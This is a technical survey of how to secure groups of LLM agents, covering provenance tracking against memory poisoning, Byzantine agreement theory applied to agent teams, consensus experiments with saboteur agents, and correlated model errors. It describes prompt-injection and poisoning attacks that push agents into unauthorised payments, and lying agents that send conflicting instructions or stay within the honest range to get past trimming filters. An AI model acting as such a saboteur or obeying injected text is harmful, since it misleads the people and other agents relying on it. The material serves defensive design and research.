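MemLineage, from May 2026, records both the writer and the sources. In the design that Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, describe, the writer's key signs each entry, and the entry lists its *parents*, the earlier entries that were in the model's context when it was written. A Merkle log, like the one in PCM, exposes later changes. Each link to a parent has a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the parent influenced the entry. The harness then computes

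distrust of an entry = the highest distrust among parents whose weight exceeds τ

where τ is a threshold the operator chooses. Before an important tool call, the harness refuses to act on an entry with an untrusted ancestor, but the agent can still use that entry to answer questions.

In tests with scripted agents, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, the one in which the attacker had no valid key. They failed when the agent itself wrote and signed a summary of the attacker's text. MemLineage stopped all three. Ouyang and Hou also tried six banking attacks from AgentDojo on a live model they had set up to trust tool output. All six succeeded both with no defence and with signatures alone, and none succeeded with MemLineage.

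The agent completed two of the six original tasks when the payments were refused, the same number as with no defence. It completed four when the attacker's account number and amount were replaced with values from a trusted bill. However, those values came from the benchmark's own answers, and a real company would need an authenticated source.

The weights are the weak point. Suppose τ is 0.3 and a customer's claim passes through five summaries. A second model judges the influence at each step, starting at 0.9 and falling by 30% each time:

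0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22

The fifth weight is below 0.3, so the last summary loses its untrusted ancestor and counts as trusted. The same happens if the harness fails to record a parent. The simplest setting gives every recorded parent a weight of 1, which keeps the label but brings back label creep. A stricter option also refuses important actions based on entries without parents, but this blocks some reminders that the user wrote directly.

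*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), published a month later, treats anything derived from an untrusted source as untrusted, however many summaries it passes through, until independent sources corroborate it. This avoids estimating influence. Motwani reports that the design allowed no successful attacks on eight models. Even then, as *Utility Under Attack* (2026) stresses, a trust label describes the channel a memory arrived through. It does not establish whether the memory is true.

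### Should agents quote or summarise?

Verbatim quotation keeps the signature valid and preserves conditions such as "if the warehouse confirms". But long originals fill the context, and a quoted email exposes every later reader to any command hidden in it. To verify even one sentence, a receiver needs the whole signed message, unless the sender signed its parts separately.

Summaries are shorter than the original messages and can combine many sources, and most of what agents tell each other doesn't need proof. A memory can also keep both summaries and originals. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) has a model answer from summaries when they contain the answer explicitly and take a slower path when they don't. That suits ordinary questions but is risky for approvals, because a summary that wrongly says Alice approved looks like an explicit answer. For payments, the harness should fetch the original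 message every time.

The harness can also pass on the original message without the model rewriting it. With variables like those in FIDES, the support agent's model could include a reference to Alice's approval in its summary, and the harness would replace the reference with her exact signed message. The payments agent's harness would check her signature and take the order number and amount from her message, regardless of the summary's label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly suggests that signed provenance could justify less restrictive labels.

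Untrusted text could still influence which approval the support agent's model attaches, so the payments agent's harness has to check that the approval is fresh and matches this refund, and that Alice hasn't withdrawn it.

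## How many liars can a group tolerate, and how much does reliable sender identity help?

A valid signature or a complete log can satisfy one receiver about one message, but agents acting on the same decision must also act consistently. Suppose the customer who complained about order 81 may have either a $120 refund or a replacement, and a coordinating agent tells the payments agent and the shipping agent which one Alice chose. If it tells the payments agent "refund" and the shipping agent "replace", the customer gets both. Each message is authentic and fresh, so neither agent sees a problem until they compare what they were told. Each must then decide whether the coordinator or the other agent is lying.

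*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents this problem as a story about generals camped around an enemy city. They have to agree on a plan by messenger, but some of them may be traitors. Researchers now call a group member *Byzantine* if it may behave arbitrarily, including telling different members different things. A Byzantine agent need not intend harm, since a prompt injection or a bug can also make an agent send contradictory messages. The theorems treat all such agents as liars.

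### What the group has to achieve

In the story, a commander sends an instruction to several lieutenants. A solution must meet two conditions:

- *Consistency*: all honest lieutenants follow the same instruction.
- *Validity*: if the commander is honest, every honest lieutenant follows the instruction the commander sent.

Validity guarantees consistency when the commander is honest. If the commander lies, the honest lieutenants may take any action, as long as they all take the same one.

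Neither condition ensures that the instruction is correct. If the coordinator misread Alice's decision and tells everyone "refund", the group meets both conditions by issuing the refund. Similarly, Lamport and colleagues note that when computers share a faulty input device, a solution can only ensure that they all use the same value.

A company could instead keep Alice's decision in one database that both agents read. That is simpler and often good enough, but a hijacked database could give the two agents different answers. The theorems are useful when no single component is trustworthy enough to be the only record of her decision.

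### Three members and one liar

Assume for now that agents do not sign their messages, but that every receiver knows who sent each message it gets. Lamport and colleagues call these *oral messages*. The coordinator tells the payments agent "refund". To be safe, the payments agent asks the shipping agent what it heard, and the shipping agent answers "replace". There are two possible explanations:

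| Who is lying | What the coordinator told the payments agent | What the coordinator told the shipping agent | What the shipping agent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping agent | Refund | Refund | Replace |
| Coordinator | Refund | Replace | Replace |

If the shipping agent is lying, then the coordinator is honest, and validity requires the payments agent to pay. If the coordinator is lying, the payments agent receives exactly the same messages, so it has to pay in that case too. Doing nothing is not a safe default, because it would violate validity if the coordinator is honest.

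By the same reasoning, the shipping agent has to ship whenever the coordinator tells it "replace", whatever the payments agent reports. So when the coordinator lies, one honest agent pays, the other ships, and the group violates consistency. Asking more questions doesn't help, because a consistent liar gives the same answers an honest agent would give under the other explanation.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. This result is correct, however, and their earlier paper gives a rigorous proof.

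The result extends to larger groups. Suppose a method let six agents tolerate two liars. Three computers could then run two agents each. An attacker who hijacked one computer would control two agents, which the method tolerates, so the two honest computers would still reach a consistent decision. But that would solve the problem for three members and one liar, which is impossible. By the same argument, a group needs at least 3t + 1 members to tolerate t liars when messages are unsigned.

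Settling for approximate agreement doesn't lower this number. Lamport and colleagues consider generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of each other, and within ten minutes of the time an honest commander orders. If three generals could manage this, a commander could order "1:00" to mean attack and "2:00" to mean retreat. A lieutenant who ended up with 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one with 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other's decision, or retreat if the other had not decided either. Two honest lieutenants' times would be at most ten minutes apart, so they could not make opposite decisions. The three generals would then have reached exact agreement, which is already known to be impossible for them.

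### Four members and one liar

With a fourth member, the honest agents can outvote the liar. Suppose a notifications agent, which writes to the customer, also needs to know what Alice chose. The method for one liar has three steps:

1. The coordinator sends its instruction to the other three agents.
2. Each of the three tells the other two which instruction it received.
3. Each takes the majority of the three values it now has, which are its own and the two reports. If there is no majority, it uses a default that all agents know, such as "hold".

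If the coordinator is honest and sends "refund", but the shipping agent reports "replace", the payments and notifications agents each have two "refund" values and one "replace", so the payments agent pays the refund and the notifications agent announces it.

If the coordinator is the liar, the other three are honest and pass on exactly what they received, so they all end up with the same three values. For example, if the coordinator sends "refund $12", "refund $120" and "replace", no value has a majority, and all three agents hold.

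Groups with more liars need more rounds. With two liars among seven members, a lying lieutenant can give different reports to different members about what the commander said. The members therefore need to agree on each report as well, so each lieutenant passes on its instruction by acting as commander in a smaller run of the same method. This quickly becomes expensive:

| Liars tolerated | Members | Rounds | Messages |
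|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,609 |

Members can combine many of these messages, and later methods need far fewer. The number of rounds is harder to reduce. Lamport and colleagues cite a proof by Fischer and Lynch that any solution must allow for t + 1 rounds to cope with t liars.

### How signatures remove the limit

The payments agent's difficulty in the group of three was that it couldn't check what the coordinator had told the shipping agent. It had only the shipping agent's word. If the coordinator signs its instructions, the shipping agent can forward the signed original, and three members are enough:

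1. The coordinator signs its instruction and sends it to the payments agent and the shipping agent.
2. Each forwards the signed instruction to the other.
3. An agent that has seen exactly one signed instruction follows it. An agent that has seen none, or two different ones, holds.

A lying shipping agent can no longer turn "refund" into "replace", because it can't produce the coordinator's signature on "replace". It can stay silent, but the payments agent still has the signed instruction it received from the coordinator, so it pays. A lying coordinator can sign both instructions, but after step 2 each agent has the two conflicting instructions, so both agents hold. They also know that the coordinator is the liar, because nobody else could have signed both.

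Signed messages work for any number of liars, although more liars require more rounds. Suppose that, in a group of four, the coordinator and the shipping agent are lying. With too few rounds, they could keep a signed "replace" secret until the last moment and then show it only to the payments agent, which would have no time to warn the notifications agent.

The members prevent this by adding their own signatures as they forward an instruction. *Byzantine Consensus in the Partially Authenticated Setting* (Lenzen, Loss and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard rule, which comes from Dolev and Strong. An instruction needs one signature in round 1, signatures from two different members in round 2, and so on. With two liars there are three rounds, so an instruction that arrives in the last round must carry three signatures. At least one of those is from an honest member, which sent the instruction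 to everyone when it signed, so the liars can't get it accepted by only one honest member.

Signatures don't help if liars control every route between the honest members. In many agent teams, all messages go through the coordinator. A lying coordinator could sign conflicting instructions to the payments agent and the shipping agent, then drop the copies they try to forward to each other. Lamport and colleagues proved that the signed method works with any number of liars as long as the honest members can reach one another directly or through other honest members. The two agents therefore need a connection that bypasses the coordinator.

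### What the theorems assume

Both methods rest on assumptions about the message system, which Lamport and colleagues number A1 to A4. The method with unsigned messages requires the first three, and the method with signed messages requires all four.

| Assumption | What could supply it for agents |
|---|---|
| A1: every message a member sends arrives correctly | A queue that resends lost messages, with a check that exposes changes |
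| A2: the receiver knows who sent each message | A certificate for each individual agent, or a secret key for each pair of agents |
| A3: a receiver can detect that a message is missing | Deadlines, synchronised clocks and a limit on how long an agent may take |
| A4: nobody can forge an honest member's signature or secretly change what it signed, and anyone can check the signature | A separate signing key for each agent, kept outside the model, and one list of public keys for everyone |

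Even the result for unsigned messages therefore assumes that "the receiver of a message knows who sent it". The agents in the group of four need this to count votes. If the shipping agent could also send a report in the notifications agent's name, the payments agent would count two votes for "replace" against one for "refund" and disobey an honest coordinator.

Lamport and colleagues suggest using fixed lines between computers to satisfy A2, since a network that passes messages along may contain faulty relays. A shared mailbox in which any agent can write any sender's name doesn't satisfy A2. Members that sign every message don't need A2 separately, because impersonating another member would require forging its signature.

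A broken connection violates A1. If messages are unsigned, it looks the same as a fault in one of the two agents it connects, so it counts toward the number of liars the group can tolerate. If messages are signed, the group only loses one route for sending them.

A3 is awkward for language models because their response times vary a lot. If an agent may take up to five minutes to write and deliver a message, and clocks differ by up to two seconds, the receiver has to wait five minutes and two seconds after the sender was due to start. For an instruction with three signatures, the wait is three times as long, or 15 minutes and six seconds. A shorter limit speeds up the decision, but more honest agents will miss the deadline and be counted as faulty.

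A message authentication code does not satisfy A4, because not everyone can check it. The coordinator must also never sign the same text twice, or a liar could replay an old "replace" as a second instruction about order 81 and make an honest coordinator look guilty. Lamport and colleagues recommend adding sequence numbers to prevent this.

The theorems also assume that honest members carry out every step correctly. If the harness forwards instructions and counts votes, a hijacked model can't change what its agent reports having received. If the model does this work, each misread or reworded instruction may count as a lie. Experiments on language models would have to measure how often that happens. The limit t also has to cover agents that fail together, such as those misled by the same poisoned email.

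### One member's instruction or everyone's own judgement

The Byzantine Generals Problem is about *broadcast*, in which one member has an instruction for the others. In *agreement*, every member starts with its own input. For example, several agents may each examine photographs of a parcel and then have to settle on "damaged" or "undamaged". Consistency still applies, but validity now means that if all honest members start with the same input, the group must settle on that input.

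The Decentralized Thoughts blog post *Broadcast from Agreement and Agreement from Broadcast* (2020) shows how to build broadcast and agreement from each other. To get broadcast from agreement, the sender sends its instruction to everyone, and the members then run agreement on what they received. To get agreement from broadcast, every member broadcasts its input and takes the majority of the inputs it receives. The second construction works only if more than half the members are honest.

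Without signatures, broadcast and agreement both require that fewer than a third of the members be liars. With signatures, broadcast tolerates any number of liars, but agreement still needs an honest majority.

An example with four agents shows why signatures can't remove the need for a majority. Two agents sign "damaged" and two sign "undamaged". Consider three situations that could produce these messages:

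- The "damaged" pair is honest and the other pair is lying. Validity requires the honest pair to settle on "damaged".
- The "undamaged" pair is honest and the other pair is lying. Validity requires the honest pair to settle on "undamaged".
- All four are honest and simply disagree.

If the liars otherwise behave exactly like honest agents with a different opinion, nobody can tell these situations apart. So when all four are honest, one pair settles on "damaged" and the other on "undamaged", which violates consistency.

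Broadcast avoids this problem because validity depends on a single sender. If the coordinator is honest, only one signed instruction exists, and the other agents can't forge another, however many of them lie. If the agents only have to carry out Alice's decision, her signature provides most of the protection they need, but the company also needs to be confident that most of the agents are honest if they have to pool their own judgements.

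### When some keys are missing or stolen

A group may include agents from outside the company whose keys nobody has registered. Lenzen and colleagues worked out how many liars such a group can tolerate when s of its n members have registered keys. For agreement, the limit is

t ≤ max(⌈s/2⌉, ⌈n/3⌉) − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The method behind this limit is simple. The members with keys reach agreement among themselves and tell the rest, who follow the majority of them. This is safe only if most members with keys are honest. If too few members have keys, the group does better to ignore the keys and use a method for unsigned messages.

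For broadcast from a sender with a registered key, the condition is 3t < n + 2s, so each additional key helps. The table applies both formulas to a group of ten:

| Members with keys | Liars tolerated in broadcast | Liars tolerated in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Seven, including the sender | 7 | 3 |
| All ten | Any number | 4 |

For agreement, eight keys would be no better than none, but a ninth would raise the limit from three liars to four. The broadcast limit for partly registered groups is less firm. Lenzen and colleagues proved that it holds for all deterministic methods and for certain random ones that rely only on short-lived secrets. But they also describe a random method that tolerates any number of liars and fails less often the more rounds it runs.

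Stolen keys do more damage than missing ones, because the other members don't know which signatures to doubt. Gordon, Katz and colleagues, in *Authenticated Broadcast with a Partially Compromised Public-Key Infrastructure*, studied groups in which the liars have copied the signing keys of some honest members. With a liars and c copied keys, where c is at least one, broadcast is possible only if

2a + min(a, c) < n

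In a group of three with one liar and one copied key, the left side is 3, so broadcast is impossible. If the shipping agent has the coordinator's key, it can sign "replace" in the coordinator's name. The payments agent then sees two signed instructions and can't tell whether the coordinator lied or the shipping agent forged one, as in the case without signatures. In a group of ten, broadcast can tolerate any number of liars when no keys are copied, but a single copied key lowers the limit to four.

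These results still require connections that identify the sender even if its signing key has leaked. Gordon and colleagues suggest using different keys for the connections and the signatures. An agent's two keys should also be stored in different places, because a thief who gets into one machine may otherwise take both.

### When several members share a name

When copies of an agent share one workload identity, a receiver can't tell which copy sent a message. In *Byzantine agreement with homonyms*, Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and colleagues (2013; main results announced in 2011) determined how many different names a group needs to reach agreement. In their model, a liar can't change its name but may share it with honest members. People can also share a name deliberately, for example to show which organisation they belong to without revealing who they are.

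The answer depends on timing. In a *synchronous* system, every message arrives within a known time. In a *partially synchronous* system, some messages may get lost or arrive late for a while, and nobody knows in advance when delivery will become reliable. With n members, t liars and ℓ names, the conditions are:

- synchronous: ℓ > 3t
- partially synchronous: ℓ > (n + 3t)/2, as well as n > 3t

In a synchronous system, a group needs more than 3t names to tolerate t liars, just as it would need more than 3t members if each had its own name. Before each step, the members that share a name exchange information and adopt a common position, so they act as a single member. A liar can disrupt this only for its own name, so t liars disrupt at most t names. At the end, every honest member adopts the result that more than 2t names report, so even one that shares a name with a liar learns the decision.

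Adding honest agents under existing names doesn't help a group tolerate more liars. A hundred agents that share three names can't tolerate even one liar, because it can send many different messages under its name in the same round and so imitate many honest agents with that name.

In a partially synchronous system, adding honest copies can even make agreement impossible. With one liar and four names, four members can reach agreement but five can't. Suppose the names are support, payments, shipping and notifications, and the fifth member is a second copy of the notifications agent. The support agent is the liar. The network delays all messages between two pairs of honest agents:

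| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Payments agent, one notifications agent | Shipping agent, the other notifications agent |
| Their own inputs | Refund | Replace |
| What the support agent tells them | Refund | Replace |
| Names they hear from | Support, payments, notifications | Support, shipping, notifications |
| Name that seems silent | Shipping | Payments |

The first pair hears "refund" from three of the four names. As far as the pair can tell, the shipping agent could be a liar that refuses to speak, and everyone else wants a refund. The pair can't wait forever for a liar, so it settles on "refund". The second pair settles on "replace" for the same reason. With only one notifications agent, at least one side would hear from no more than two names and would have to wait.

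The general condition follows from the same idea. A member can wait for at most ℓ − t names, because t may stay silent. Any two sets of ℓ − t names have at least ℓ − 2t names in common. To rule out conflicting decisions, at least one name in common must belong to a single honest member, who can't have supported both decisions. Liars may hold t of the names in common, and another n − ℓ may be shared by several members, since each member beyond the first ℓ can add one shared name. So ℓ − 2t must exceed t + (n − ℓ), which gives ℓ > (n + 3t)/2.

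Limiting how much a liar can send makes a large difference. If each liar can send each recipient only one message per round, and members can count identical messages, t + 1 names are enough even in a partially synchronous system. The group still needs more than 3t members. Receivers can then count members instead of names, because a liar can no longer pass for a crowd. The table shows the number of names a group needs to tolerate one liar:

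| Members | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Either, with one message per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 12 | 2 |

A gateway could enforce the one-message limit on agents, but it would have to tell the copies apart. The company would then have individual identities and could probably pass them to the receivers.

Knowing how many agents share each name also helps. Tran-The (2013) studied this for synchronous systems in *Problème du Consensus dans le Modèle Homonyme*. If twelve agents share four names and nobody knows how the names are distributed, the group tolerates one liar. If everyone knows that exactly three agents share each name, it tolerates two. An operator that runs a fixed number of copies can easily publish that number.

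### When liars can use other members' names

Members that share a name usually share a key too, and any of them can leak it. *Homonyms with forgeable identifiers*, a 2012 paper, considers liars that can send messages under some of the other members' names. If k names are forgeable in a synchronous system, agreement is possible only if

- ℓ > 2t + k without signatures
- ℓ > t + k with signatures, where liars can also forge the signatures that belong to those k names

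Tran-The's thesis, which contains the full proofs, counts the liars' own names among the k forgeable names, since a liar can always let other liars use its name. With seven names and one liar, the group can therefore tolerate four forgeable names without signatures (the liar's own and three others) and five with signatures.

These limits are looser than they would be if every forgeable name counted as a liar, because an honest member whose name a liar borrows still sends its real messages. The liar can contradict those messages but can't stop them. If every forgeable name did count as a liar, a group without signatures would need more than 3k names, so a group of seven could have only two forgeable names.

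At worst, then, such a name gives every receiver two contradictory versions and tells it nothing. There are k − t of these names, because the other t belong to the liars themselves. Setting them aside leaves ℓ − (k − t) names, and the usual limits apply to those:

- Without signatures, more than 3t names must remain, which gives ℓ > 2t + k. In the example, setting aside three of the seven names leaves four, just enough for one liar.
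- With signatures, more than 2t must remain, which gives ℓ > t + k. Setting aside four of the seven leaves three, enough for an honest majority.

This explains where the formulas come from but doesn't prove that a method exists, because the members don't know which names to set aside.

All these limits also assume a fixed list of names. *Permissionless Consensus* (2023) proves that agreement is impossible if liars can invent new identities and nothing else limits their combined power.

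## Do groups of language models reach the agreement that the theorems allow?

The theorems assume that honest members follow the method exactly, as ordinary code can. Several research groups have tested whether language models can reach agreement by exchanging messages with only a prompt to guide them. The models often fail, even when none of them lies.

### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a simple decision. Each agent started with a whole number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer any number. In every round, each agent proposed a number, explained its choice to all the others and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all honest agents ended with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

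Ordinary programs could solve this in one round by all taking the lowest number. The language models succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs without any liars, and many of the other runs reached the time limit. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Qwen3-14B succeeded 75.4% of the time when the prompt didn't mention malicious agents and 59.1% when it warned that there might be some, although there were none in either case.

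Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four saboteurs to a group of eight honest agents. Even one made success much less likely, although the theorems allow a group of nine to tolerate two. The saboteurs mostly kept the group from finishing, which in a payments system would mean refunds that never get decided. They rarely got the group to stop on an invalid result.

These saboteurs were also weaker than the liars in the theorems, because they had to send everyone the same message and couldn't block messages or pose as another agent. Since all the honest agents saw the same list of proposals, they could have agreed by all applying any one fixed rule to it.

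### Discarding extreme values

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) describes a similar game with 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. The theorems allow for up to seven liars alongside 15 honest agents, but the groups often failed with far fewer. Anand and Pappas then added a filter from the classical theory. If there may be f liars, ordinary code sorts the numbers an agent receives, removes the f lowest and the f highest, and passes the rest to the model.

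Suppose five honest agents propose 21, 23, 24, 25 and 27, and two saboteurs propose 1 and 49. With f = 2, the code removes 1, 21, 27 and 49 and gives the model only 23, 24 and 25.

A saboteur's number can survive this filter only if it lies within the range of the honest agents' numbers. If it survives, the code has removed two numbers at or below it and two at or above it. At most one number in each pair can belong to the other saboteur, so at least one in each pair came from an honest agent.

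The table shows how often the honest agents agreed. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

| Temperature | Two saboteurs, no filter | Two saboteurs, filter | Four saboteurs, no filter | Four saboteurs, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials, so the unfiltered rates are rough. In another set of runs with two saboteurs and no filter, the agreement rate varied between 20% and 70% depending on the number of rounds. But the filter helped in every comparison with saboteurs. It also helped when f was higher than the number of saboteurs. With f set to six, groups agreed every time with four, two or no saboteurs, while unfiltered groups without saboteurs agreed 60% of the time. The filter probably helps honest agents partly by leaving them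 fewer numbers to choose from.

The saboteurs were easy to filter out because they didn't know about the filter and were instructed to push towards the ends of the range, which it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a saboteur who stays within the honest range could evade the filter.

For example, the two saboteurs could both send 21 to some honest agents and 27 to others. After filtering, some agents would be left with 21, 23 and 24, and others with 24, 25 and 27. Nothing in either list looks suspicious. In the classical method, each agent then follows a fixed rule, such as taking the average. That would give 22.7 for some agents and 25.3 for others, which is closer together than they started, and further rounds would narrow the gap. But a language model can pick any number, so one agent could choose 21 and another 27. The proof that the agents converge depends on both the filter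 and the averaging rule.

A saboteur can also influence which value the group settles on. If honest estimates of a fair refund range from $12 to $120, the saboteur can argue for $119 without proposing a value outside that range.

### Agreeing on an answer in words

Code can't sort written answers from low to high, so a filter for them needs a score. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) has each agent report its confidence in its answer. With this method, agents often agreed on school maths problems even when six of seven were malicious, far more than the theorems allow. This result is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee agreement for any kind of input and any behaviour by the malicious agents. In this test, honest agents could recheck the maths themselves, and the malicious agents didn't exploit the confidence scores.

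Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, had the liars report full confidence, and the method collapsed. In their own design, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent scores the answers itself:

1. The agent writes an answer and sends it to its neighbours.
2. Its own model scores every answer it receives, as well as its own, from 0 to 1.
3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
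4. It rewrites its answer using the rest, and the process repeats.

Lee and colleagues tested four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol alongside three liars on problems from the HMMT mathematics competition. The honest agents solved every problem before any discussion. After six rounds of discussion, their accuracy was 93% with SAC and 10% with self-reported confidence. SAC prevented most of the damage, but the honest agents would have done slightly better by keeping their initial answers.

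Weaker agents had more room to improve, and in a test with small open-weight models, SAC raised their accuracy on a maths benchmark from about 43% to 55–60%, depending on which agents could talk to each other. The liars in all these tests only repeated a weak model's answers with false confidence, rather than trying to write wrong answers that would score well.

In DecentLLMs, which Jo and Park (2025) describe in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, worker agents answer a question independently, and a separate group of evaluator agents scores every answer on five criteria, including factual accuracy and logic. The evaluators exchange their scores and combine them using the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all their scores. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If four honest evaluators give an answer 90, 92, 95 and 96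 and a liar gives it 0, the average drops to 74.6, but the median is 92.

This protection requires an honest majority of evaluators. In one example with eight honest evaluators, the system chose a correct answer when there were up to six dishonest evaluators, but chose a malicious worker's answer when there were seven. Honest evaluators also made mistakes. In the same example, a wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0 and a correct one received 55.6.

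DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two voting methods. However, Jo and Park didn't run the rival systems, but assumed that each would accept a middling answer. The malicious workers in their test were also easy to spot, because they inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random.

SAC doesn't need a trusted group of evaluators, and no agent's score affects what another agent discards. But SAC needs 91 model calls for seven agents and six rounds, whereas DecentLLMs needs roughly one per worker and one per evaluator. Both designs assume that a model can judge an answer by reading it. That works for mathematics, but a false report that Alice approved a refund can be as well written as a true one.

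### Do newer models agree more reliably?

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that a model's agents no longer settle on a common choice above a critical group size, and that this size is larger for more capable models. Tests on recent models show both near-perfect agreement and persistent failures.

In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) tested three sizes each of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 on staffing decisions. In the easier task, four agents each held one fact about the coming week, and the group needed all four facts to work out how many workers to schedule. The agents' final estimates were accurate and within one worker of each other in 220 of 240 runs when they could explain their estimates, compared with 8 when they could send only numbers.

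In the harder task, six agents had to notice that two of their facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. The table shows how many of 40 runs ended with accurate agreement when the agents shared explanations:

| Model | Pooling facts | Reconciling facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 3 |
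| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 5 |

Gao used a low reasoning setting and told the agents that the group's decision would be the median of their estimates, but never told them to agree. In 30% of the reconciliation runs with explanations, the median was accurate although the agents still disagreed. An accurate median may be enough when ordinary code takes the median, but the disagreement is dangerous if each agent acts on its own estimate.

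Conflicting interests make agreement harder. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) describes a game in which 36 agents had to choose the same colour to earn anything, but half would earn more from red and half from blue. Each agent could see only its neighbours' choices. GPT-5.6 Sol reached unanimity in 129 of 180 games, and six older open-weight models in 165 of 2,160. The shape of the network mattered even for GPT-5.6. When the agents formed tight clusters with few links between them, they never agreed without messages and agreed in 18 of 30 games with messages. In networks with a few well-connected hubs, they agreed in 28 of 30 games without messages and in all 30 with messages.

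Neither study included liars. Among these agreement experiments, only the HMMT test by Lee and colleagues clearly combined a frontier model with agents working against the group. The experiments also either labelled each message with its true sender or assumed secure keys, so no agent could send a message in another's name. Groups that also had to work out who sent each message would probably do worse.

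### Do separate agents make separate mistakes?

Software engineers have long hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the outputs. This works well if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether they do.

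Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all used the same specification but worked separately. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

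Given the versions' individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. Others had forgotten that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Students at different universities made some of the same mistakes because the same parts of the problem were difficult for everyone.

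The experiment covered only one small program. Some supporters of the method criticised it, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work. They had concluded only that voting may provide less reliability than expected if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. AI-written code shows the same pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites one study in which a vote among three AI-written versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131, and another in which combining different models gave less than half the improvement expected if they failed independently.

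Language models have more in common than those students did, since they learn from overlapping data and many are variants of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

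Voting can be worse than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select that answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

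Voting still helps when the errors are random slips. In one test in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), voting corrected 36 of 37 failures by individual agents. But the test covered only seven chemical substances, and each model failed mostly on a few of them, so the paper treats the result as weak evidence about correlation.

### How much are ten signatures worth?

Suppose ten copies of a reviewing agent read the file on order 81, and each uses its own key to sign a statement that Alice approved the refund. The payments agent's harness checks the ten signatures. The signatures prove that ten agents made the statement, but if a forged note in the file fooled one copy, it probably fooled the others too.

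*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a group is worth:

effective number of votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of agents. The correlation ρ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents are always right or wrong together. In the paper's measurements, repeated answers from the same model had correlations between 0.53 and 0.97.

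| Correlation | Ten agents are worth | A hundred agents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 votes | 100 votes |
| 0.2 | 3.6 votes | 4.8 votes |
| 0.53 | 1.7 votes | 1.9 votes |
| 0.97 | 1.0 votes | 1.0 votes |

The formula comes from the variance of the average vote. Random errors cancel out as a group of independent agents grows, but when agents are correlated, part of the error remains however many vote, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also shows. The correlation depends on the task, so the table doesn't give the exact value of ten signatures on a refund.

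Correlated failures also make a group more likely to have more liars than it can tolerate. Without signatures, a group of ten agents can tolerate three liars. If each agent has an independent 5% chance of being hijacked, the chance that four or more are hijacked is about 0.1%. If the agents are copies that all fall for the same email, that chance is 5%.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) chooses which reviewers must approve an action based on how often they have failed together, instead of just counting them. This requires a record of their past errors. *MiniRep* (2026) adjusts votes using a list of which agents are clones, and suggests getting the list from a registry of each agent's provider or model. Signatures don't identify the model, so if the registry is wrong, an operator could present ten copies of one model as ten different models.

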